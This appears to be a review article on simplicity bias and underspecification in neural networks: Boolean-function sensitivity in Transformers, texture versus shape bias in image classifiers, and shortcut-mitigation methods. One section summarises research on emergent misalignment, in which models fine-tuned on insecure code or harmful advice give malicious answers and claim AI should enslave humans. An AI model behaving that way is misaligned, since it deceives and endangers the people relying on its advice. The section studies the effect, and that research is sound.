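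Their experiments agree with the theorem. In Transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and for the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the error suddenly fell to zero.

Another experiment connects sharpness to how Transformers label new inputs. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of ten bits, trained Transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and completed each function with the models' labels for the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones. The researchers then trained new Transformers on all 1,024 labels from either the true or the completed function. Sharpness was lower for the completed functions, so the original Transformers had generalized to functions in flatter parts of the loss landscape.

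The difficulty disappears if the network can work in steps, giving the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the next bit and the previous answer, so its sensitivity is at most 2. With this arrangement, called a scratchpad, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem describes the landscape but not the path training takes through it, and it covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole sequence. Most language models are decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The theorem's reliance on very long inputs is also a serious limitation, as a stronger theorem shows. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once inputs are long enough, a Transformer with random weights almost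 certainly has some inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the label unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, but neither does a function that copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Random weights will therefore almost never compute this copy function on long enough inputs, even though it is one of the simplest functions and Transformers reliably learn it at moderate lengths, as the paper's experiments confirm. A proof about very long inputs can explain the direction of the bias, but it cannot predict what a Transformer will fail to learn at a given length.

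### Learning from inputs with flipped bits

Bhattamishra and colleagues had corrupted the labels, but Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) corrupted the inputs in *Trapped by Simplicity*. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit with probability p before showing the string to the network. After training, they tested on clean strings whether the network had learned the true function.

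With 2,000 training examples, Transformers did very well at learning majority votes of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50. Among 300 networks of each kind, trained with different settings, the median Transformer beat the best LSTM even at modest noise levels and came close to the highest accuracy that the noise allows. Transformers also learned a parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs, which almost never learned it once there was any noise. Size does not explain the difference, since the median LSTM in the parity task had about 47,000 weights and the median Transformer about 33,000.

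These tasks are unusually favourable for learning from noisy data. For parity, and for a majority vote of an odd number of bits, the best way to predict the label from a noisy string is to apply the true function to it. With four relevant bits and p = 0.2, the parity of the noisy string matches the true label only 56.5% of the time, but no other rule does better. A network that minimises its error on noisy data will therefore learn the right function.

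Most functions lack this property. Suppose the true function outputs 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and p = 0.3. When those bits are all 1 in the noisy input, the probability that they were all 1 in the clean string is 0.7³, or about 34%, so 0 is the better guess even then. Always answering 0 is right on 87.5% of the noisy examples, while applying the true function is right on 83.6%, so the best predictor is a constant, the simplest kind of function.

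Peters and colleagues calculated how much simplicity the noise adds on average. A function of n bits chosen at random has a sensitivity of about n/2, while the best predictor for its noisy version has, for large n, a sensitivity of about

(n/π) arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ).

For 20 bits, noise of p = 0.2 lowers the best predictor's sensitivity from 10 to about 6.9 on average, though the researchers found a few functions for which noise raises it.

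They then trained Transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on at least five of its ten input bits. The networks predicted noisy data about as well as possible, with little overfitting, but usually failed on clean strings. They learned the true function only when it was about as accurate on noisy data, and about as sensitive, as the best predictor. This alone is weak evidence against the Transformers' bias, because any learner that successfully minimises its error will prefer a simpler function that predicts the noisy labels better.

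To isolate the bias, the researchers looked for a "trap", a simpler function that predicts the noisy labels almost exactly as well as the true one. Their true function outputs 1 when three or four of its eight relevant bits are ones. With p = 0.2, the best predictor also outputs 1 for two ones. Direct calculation shows that this change lowers the sensitivity from 3.5 to 2.6 but raises accuracy on noisy strings only from 62.0% to 62.4%. The two functions disagree on 11% of strings. On 10,000 training examples, the simpler function would make about 40 more correct predictions, little more than chance variation, so the data barely favour either.

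The Transformers moved towards the trap. LSTMs did not learn the true function either, because they memorised the training examples. The team then added a term to the Transformers' loss,

−λ × (sensitivity of the learned function),

which rewards sensitive functions. (The paper's abstract describes it the wrong way round, as a penalty on high sensitivity.) With λ = 1, the vast majority of the Transformers came much closer to the true function. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity had kept them from it, although it concerns a single, specially chosen function, and only a narrow range of λ worked. The term did not help with a majority vote of four bits at p = 0.32, where the simpler predictor is much more accurate on noisy data. On that task, LSTMs did about as well as Transformers.

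### Noisy features and large features

Paren compared Transformers with feedforward networks on parities that differed in predictivity and availability. Availability falls as the number of bits grows. Feedforward networks did best on large parities with little noise, but often memorised the training data when features were noisy. Transformers tolerated low predictivity better but had more trouble with low availability. More training data widened both gaps.

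Part of the Transformers' trouble is slow training. The table gives their accuracy on a perfectly predictive parity feature of 18 bits.

| Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the Transformers overfitted, learning the training labels but not the rule. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, they were undertrained and predicted even the training labels no better than a coin toss. Training them for ten times as many steps solved the problem completely. The two failures look similar if only accuracy on new data is measured, but the first calls for more data and the second for longer training.

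Training for longer does not fully remove the slowdown. On 22-bit parities, Transformers trained on 24,000 examples reached 90.4% accuracy on their training data and 59.7% on new data. Those trained on 240,000 examples, for ten times as many steps, reached only 77.1% on their training data but 70.2% on new data. Paren suggests, but has not tested, that attention finds the relevant bits from a gradient signal that becomes noisier as the examples become more varied. In one experiment with a fixed number of steps, it helped to train on a tenth of the data for 90% of the steps and on all of it for the rest.

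In the test with five weak features and one perfect parity, Transformers trained on an endless stream of examples still struggled after longer training. Paren attributes this to their strong preference for simple functions, which leaves them little to learn when no simple function predicts well and they cannot memorise. The size of the weak features also mattered. With 8,000 examples, both architectures began to miss the perfect feature when it had 14 bits, rather than ten, if the weak features had only two bits each.

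Another data set had five features in a strict order, from a 4-bit parity that matched the label 60% of the time to a 12-bit parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, a small Transformer did best, at nearly 78% accuracy, because most of the feedforward networks overfitted. With much more data, the feedforward networks did clearly better, and the Transformers never fitted the training set completely.

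These comparisons do not isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, Paren's Transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the feedforward networks. They also trained with weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a lower learning rate. Weight decay and dropout discourage memorising, so they could explain some of the Transformers' tolerance of noise. A lack of capacity is less likely to explain their trouble with large parities, because with new examples at every step, a feedforward network of about 2,000 weights learned 18-bit parities, while a Transformer of about 40,000 weights struggled with eight bits.

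### From bit strings to language models

None of these studies trained a large language model. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly applied measures of simplicity bias to small networks, without checking them on large ones. The pattern was weaker even on the modestly more realistic task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on this task, both learned increasingly sensitive functions, but the Transformers' functions did not consistently end up less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

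Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly each of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) affected the output of three pretrained language models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Between five and ten tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half. The first and last tokens mattered most, and every token had some effect. Haris and colleagues argue that low average sensitivity cannot fully explain this concentration, because the mathematical bound that links the two would allow up to 1,024 influential tokens. The measurements do not show that the architecture caused the concentration, since the next word in ordinary text may depend on only a few earlier ones.

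Hahn and Rofin expect this bias to help Transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have limited sensitivity. The sentiment of a review, for instance, often depends on a few words. Peters and colleagues worry about tasks such as arithmetic, where changing one digit changes the answer. They suggest that errors and randomness in training text could lead language models to learn a simpler rule than the correct one, but they have not tested this on text. In their experiments with random functions, the best predictor usually equalled the true function when fewer than about 10% of the bits were flipped. A language model can also avoid computing a highly sensitive function all at once by writing out intermediate steps, as in the scratchpad experiment.

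## Which concept a model learns when several match its labels

In the trap experiment with flipped bits, two functions fitted the training data almost equally well. With photographs and text, such functions often correspond to concepts that people have names for. A photograph labelled "cat" usually shows both a cat's outline and its fur, so a network could learn either one as the label's meaning. A collection of bad medical advice fits both the concept "bad medical advice" and the wider concept "bad advice". These are cases of underspecification. The labels fix the concept only on inputs like those in training, and the learner's bias determines how it extends to other inputs.

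Researchers were surprised to find that image networks learned something more local than the concept people had in mind, while language models learned something much broader.

### Cat shapes with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on images whose shape matched one label and whose texture matched another. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised the original cat, but gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for the repainted version.

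The full test, known as the cue-conflict test, has 1,280 such images. The team made them from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures in 16 categories, and used only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which ignores answers that match neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

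One possible reason is that a network can predict most ImageNet labels without using overall shape. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image only as small patches and add up the evidence from each. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 86.4% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Even with 9 × 9 patches, the figure was 70.0%.

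Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. The BagNet with the smallest patches reached 10.0% accuracy on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn either texture or shape, depending on the data.

### Data or architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is easier for networks to learn than shape. They trained networks from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. In their fairest comparison, each image was a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least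 as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and fewer passes through it. Networks trained on Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images also favoured shape over texture, so something about training on ImageNet must push networks towards texture.

Image classifiers prefer texture to shape partly because of how developers crop the training photographs. They usually use random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of the picture. Such a crop often cuts off an animal's outline but keeps some of its fur, so texture is a more reliable feature than shape. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

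They then went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time. Random colour distortion, blur and noise raised the shape bias to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%, and applying the distortions more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so some of the texture the network had stopped using was useful for predicting those labels.

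Changing the architecture had less effect. Replacing convolution with attention gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matched convolutional network. The networks still encoded some information about shape. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, linear decoders could identify the shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. Later layers lost some of the shape information.

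The order of the training data also affects which concept a network learns. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained a ResNet-50 on images that started with the blur, faint colours and low contrast of a newborn's vision and gradually came to match an adult's. Its shape bias was 0.90, compared with 0.34 for the same network trained on clear images throughout. A milder version of the training gave a shape bias of 0.70 and slightly better accuracy on ordinary photographs than the standard training.

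The preference for shape appeared early and lasted after the images had become clear. The shape bias was lower when Lu and colleagues used the same range of distortions in random order. Gradient starvation is a possible explanation. Contrast mattered most, raising the shape bias to 0.73 on its own, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41.

### What the cue-conflict test measures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original test exaggerates the difference between people and networks. Style transfer often carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also applies the texture to the background, so the texture fills more of the image than the object does. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

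*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* had already found that networks rely more on a feature when it covers a larger area. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) directly supports the objection about backgrounds, reporting that removing the texture outside the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

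Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled large patches to disrupt global shape and smaller ones to disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions.

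| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision Transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape by this measure. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

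Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling patches may simply do more damage than smoothing surfaces. To compare the two kinds of alteration fairly, they calculated

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images),

where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, computed from a fixed set of hand-designed image features. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture after all.

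The objection is valid, but Jiang and colleagues changed the type of alteration as well as its scale. Warping probably leaves small parts more recognisable than shuffling does. Their blur also weakened edges, and one of their two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value. A network that relies on local shape could therefore produce the same result.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that many of the original conflicting images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet networks could choose from all their labels instead of 16 categories, their answers matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The shape bias score also does not show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% gets the same score as one that is right 80% and 20% of the time.

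Kim and colleagues made new images that show either a shape or a texture, using categories that people can easily recognise from that cue alone. On these images, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. But because each new image contains only one cue, the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue. The cue it recognises better may not be the one it follows when the two disagree.

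The claim of a texture bias holds in a narrower form. Ordinary ImageNet networks tend to follow texture when it conflicts with an object's overall outline, but they also need small-scale shape. They seem to favor local detail, whether texture or shape, which also fits the success of BagNets.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model joins an image network to a language model so that people can ask it questions about pictures. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such models the cue-conflict test as a multiple-choice question. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above that of ResNet-50 but below the human figure of 96%. Rewording the question could shift one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. That model must have had information about both cues, and its language model helped determine which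 it used.

Training with text seems to encourage models to use shape. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still rely mainly on texture in a new set of images whose shape and texture conflict, while networks trained with language guidance shift markedly towards shape. But text isn't essential, since Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape both in an open version of CLIP and in DINOv2, which learns from a large collection of images without captions.

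Recognising a shape without any texture is harder. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on plain silhouettes of objects and animals. Its hardest set contains 1,160 characters from the Pokémon games. The table gives the percentage that some of the models named correctly.

| Model | Full-colour picture | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 49.5 |
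| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 53.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6 | 27.4 |

Baranwal and colleagues attribute the drop to a universal dependence on texture, but in their results Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost as well with silhouettes, and 16 open models lost only 0.9 percentage points on average on a set of thin objects. Silhouettes also lack colour and all the lines inside the outline, and they were shrunk to at most 200 pixels on the longer side. The drop therefore shows that most of the models needed more than an outline, but not that they needed texture specifically. All four models in the table date from 2025, so newer models may score differently.

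### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on a large amount of other data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user about them. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. Some answers were malicious, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values.

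The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, so the models must have learned something from the context in which it appeared. Other teams later produced the effect by training models on harmful advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. Experts who were asked in a survey to predict such results failed to do so.

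Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the model eight harmless, open-ended questions many times and having another language model score the answers. For example, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense. A model that has become misaligned in this way still gives many normal answers.

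### A narrow solution that training passes over

A model that gave bad medical advice and behaved normally otherwise would fit the medical training data too. Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), investigated why fine-tuning doesn't usually produce one. They obtained such a model by adding a penalty for any change in its answers on other topics:

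loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ × (divergence from the original model on other topics).

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can learn the narrow solution with this method, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it learns the general one in ordinary training.

Soligo and colleagues compared the solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the weights. Stability is how little the loss rises when random noise disturbs the learned change. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. These measures are closely related to small weights and flatness, two ways to define simplicity, so by those definitions the general solution is simpler.

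The general solution also affected the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data more than the narrow one did. This suggests that the model had already learned a broad concept of harmful or malicious text, probably because the concept helps predict what people write. Fine-tuning could then strengthen that concept instead of building a new one.

A small calculation shows how a preference for small changes can spread a narrow lesson. Suppose the model already has an internal quantity that controls how harmful its answers are, and a signal that equals a on medical questions and 0 on all others. Fine-tuning can add a constant b to the harmfulness of every answer, and it can also add w times the medical signal. All the training questions are medical, so fitting them requires b + aw = 1. The solution with the smallest b² + w² is

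b = 1/(1 + a²), w = a/(1 + a²).

If a = 1, half of the added harmfulness appears on every topic, even though the model identifies medical questions perfectly. If a = 0.5, 80% of it does. A solution that adds harmfulness only on medical questions needs b = 0 and w = 1/a, which raises b² + w² from 0.8 to 4 when a = 0.5. A language model is far more complicated, but the same reasoning applies if it has a strong general signal for harmfulness and a weaker one for the topic.

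### Answer length and recovery

Rao and colleagues tested how robust the effect is by training Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. The harmful advice made the model misbehave. Only 40 safe examples returned it to normal, and a second round of harmful training then had little effect.

This apparent immunity arose because the safe answers happened to be much longer than the harmful ones. After the team made the lengths similar, a second round of harmful training produced misbehaviour again. Answer length therefore explains much of the model's apparent recovery, but it cannot explain the original misbehaviour, which appeared before the model had seen any safe answers. The team did not test whether changing the length of the harmful answers would reduce that original misbehaviour.

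The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than its results support, and Rao and colleagues say they have not ruled out the effect. They do cast doubt on an earlier report that a sudden change inside the model marks the start of misbehaviour. In their runs, such changes did not reliably coincide with changes in the model's answers.

### The search for another solution

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for better-behaved models that fit the harmful data equally well. They fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying only how the step size rose and fell during training. They then compared pairs of runs in which the model with the lower training loss also behaved better on other topics.

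With 24 test questions, the better-behaved model in such a pair led by as much as 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the largest lead was about 1.5 to 4 points, so the larger differences were mostly chance. Across the runs, models with lower training loss tended to behave worse. This agrees with the finding that ordinary training does not arrive at the narrow solution, but the search was limited. The comparison also required a training loss at least as low, which would exclude a narrow solution that fits the training data slightly less well.

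Another of their results is harder to explain by a general concept of harm. They fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Part of the effect may therefore be forgetting, in which almost any new training erodes the model's earlier safety training.

Zhang and colleagues also used the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. How far the misbehaviour spreads to a question therefore depends partly on how the original model represents that question.

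### Distance from the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, developed this idea into a general account. They averaged the original model's activity on the fine-tuning questions, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 other questions lay from that average. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the average got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

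That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring questions at a time and reported the correlation from the model layer where it was strongest. With the advice data, open-ended questions also tended to lie closer to the training examples, so distance may partly reflect how much freedom a question leaves for a harmful answer. They found no such pattern with the insecure code, so that explanation doesn't apply there.

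The format of the data also mattered. The team rewrote medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and the insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. For the same content, the code format produced about half as much misbehaviour as the advice format. This would make sense if models apply what they learned mainly to similar inputs, because the test questions resemble requests for advice much more than programming tasks.

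Li and colleagues disagree with Soligo and colleagues about whether there is a single general solution. Soligo's team reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful data shift their internal activity in almost the same direction. In a model called Olmo, Li's team found the same for medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04.

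Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction from its activity reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found with insecure code instead raised the share to 15.3%. So no single misalignment direction works for every data set.

Another common explanation is that the model adopts an evil persona. The team tested this without fine-tuning, by instructing models to act evil or showing them eight examples of evil answers. The models' answers became harmful, but unlike in the fine-tuned models, the harm did not decline on average with distance from the insecure code used for fine-tuning. A persona that applies equally to every topic is therefore a poor description of what fine-tuning produces.

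These findings change the explanation of emergent misalignment more than they challenge its existence. The effects of training on bad medical advice still spread to questions about other subjects, but unevenly and to a degree researchers can partly predict. Li and colleagues did not train narrow models or measure their efficiency, so their results do not overturn the comparison between narrow and general solutions for medical advice. It is less certain that the general solution has the same advantage for insecure code.

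### Simple relative to an existing model

The narrower rule "give bad medical advice" takes longer to describe than "give bad advice" because it adds a condition about the topic. In the two-part code, that condition adds bits to the model and corrects no mistakes, since every training example is medical. No amount of bad medical advice will favour the narrow rule, because both rules predict it equally well. Normal answers on other topics would favour it, because the general rule gets them wrong. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues has a similar effect.

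The general rule has a short description only if the model already has a concept of bad advice. A network with random weights would have to learn from the medical examples what makes advice bad, and might instead memorise phrases about drugs and doses. For a fine-tuned model, the description only has to cover the change to the existing model, so pretraining can lower the description length of a feature.

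The same reasoning may explain why image networks differ in how much they rely on shape. A network that starts from random weights and is trained on small crops of photographs has no representation of an animal's outline to build on, and fur is an easy way to predict the label. CLIP and DINOv2 have learned from far larger collections, so a classifier built on top of them can use shape without having to learn much more. This comparison is only suggestive, because CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained with different methods from ordinary networks.

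Explaining which concept a model learns by what it already represents would be circular if researchers could infer those representations only from the concept it learned. Applying decoders to untrained networks and measuring distances before fine-tuning both avoid this problem, but these methods don't predict everything. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, leaving its meaning almost unchanged, the harmfulness scores of the variants differed by 51 to 74 points on average. Distance from the training examples hardly predicted these differences (correlations between −0.06 and −0.12). A direction in the original model's activity, fitted to the scores of other questions, predicted them better (correlations from 0.53 to 0.75), so that activity contained relevant information that a single distance missed.

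## Changing which solution wins

A developer who finds that a network has learned the wrong feature, or shortcut, can try changing the loss function or optimiser, rewarding sensitive functions, or limiting the amount of data. Other methods change the balance of the examples, the network's last layer, the number of models or the architecture. These methods differ most in how much the developer has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

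### Balancing the groups

If a shortcut matches the label in most training images, the obvious remedy is to give the exceptions more influence. To do this, the developer needs to know each image's group, meaning its combination of label and shortcut. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the group sizes for the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. The table shows two ways to balance the groups. Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by 4,795/(4n), where n is the size of its group, and subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest.

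| Group | Images | Weight per image | Images kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common kind of bird, usual background | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| More common kind of bird, other background | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Less common kind of bird, usual background | 1,057 | 1.13 | 56 |
| Less common kind of bird, other background | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |

Before balancing, a rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 images (95%) correctly. After either correction, it is right half the time, so the background no longer helps predict the label.

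Subsampling discards more than 95% of the images. Reweighting keeps them all but may have little effect on a network that fits every example. According to a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, a linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the boundary with the largest margin. Multiplying an example's loss by 21 has the same effect as adding 20 copies of it, and copies don't move that boundary. Reweighting such a classifier therefore works only if weight decay or early stopping keeps it from reaching that boundary. Subsampling can move the boundary because it removes examples.

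Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss during training. It needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one network normally, then training a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The first network tends to follow the shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails.

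Kirichenko and colleagues compared these methods by accuracy in the worst group. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. The table includes their own method, which retrains only the last layer.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
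| Ordinary training | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| JTT | validation data | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Subsampling | training and validation data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | not reported |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

JTT depends on group labels more than its description suggests, because its developers used them to choose its settings. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites results for JTT with settings chosen by average accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy then falls from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, so without group labels it does no better than ordinary training does in the table.

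Newer methods need fewer group labels to get the same result. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each image by how well it fits a reference distribution. Images of birds on an unusual background get high weights, as do those of birds on the usual background if the scene lies near the boundary between land and water. The method uses group labels only for the validation data, but matches or exceeds several methods that use them for all the training data.

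### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network in the ordinary way. They then discard the last layer, freeze everything before it, and fit a new last layer to held-out data with equal-sized groups. They repeat this fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute size sets many to zero, which removes features that don't help on balanced data. Refitting the last layer takes minutes even for a large network.

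The new last layer can only use information that the frozen layers provide, so its success on Waterbirds implies that the ordinary network already represented the birds well but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey.

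That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to represent birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. The team also trained small networks from random weights on pairs of joined pictures, in which one picture was a handwritten digit that served as the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still classify the other picture accurately when that picture showed a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, a new last layer classified even the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

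Shah and colleagues found that networks ignore the vehicles, but their data had no exceptions. A few exceptions leave an error that the digit cannot remove, and this error is probably enough to make the earlier layers learn the vehicles.

Retraining the last layer is less effective against the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet photographs of Geirhos and colleagues. This raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the repainted photographs had given a shape bias of 81%, so much of the preference for texture must come from the earlier layers.

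Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. It improved worst-group accuracy, but the classifier remained susceptible to shortcuts. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the earlier layers, which last-layer retraining leaves unchanged, have stopped responding to the shortcut.

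### When group labels are missing or scarce

Waterbirds has at least 56 training images in every group, and its developers know which group each image belongs to. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods under conditions closer to medical practice, with little data, an extremely strong shortcut, and almost no exceptions to it even in the validation set.

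Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the model's decisions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes small changes to an image until the model changes its answer, then adds the altered image to the training data with the correct label. If changing only the background switches the model's answer from "water bird" to "land bird", the altered image becomes a new exception to the shortcut. This method was also the only one of the five that needed no group labels. Bender had helped to develop it, so a comparison by another team would be useful. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

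They ran the other four methods twice, once with true group labels and once with labels from an automated tool that groups images by the regions that most influenced the model. The tool worked poorly on complicated features and very small groups. The validation set also contained so few exceptions that the researchers couldn't choose settings reliably, even with true labels.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies edits in more detail. An edit might replace a background or remove a watermark, and training on edited images teaches the network that the replaced part doesn't affect the label. This raises the question of what happens if the edits cover only some of the shortcuts. In Alavi's linear model, every feature has a strength. A classifier labels an image correctly if

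core strength + strengths of shortcuts that agree with the label − strengths of shortcuts that disagree > 0,

where only shortcuts without an edit count.

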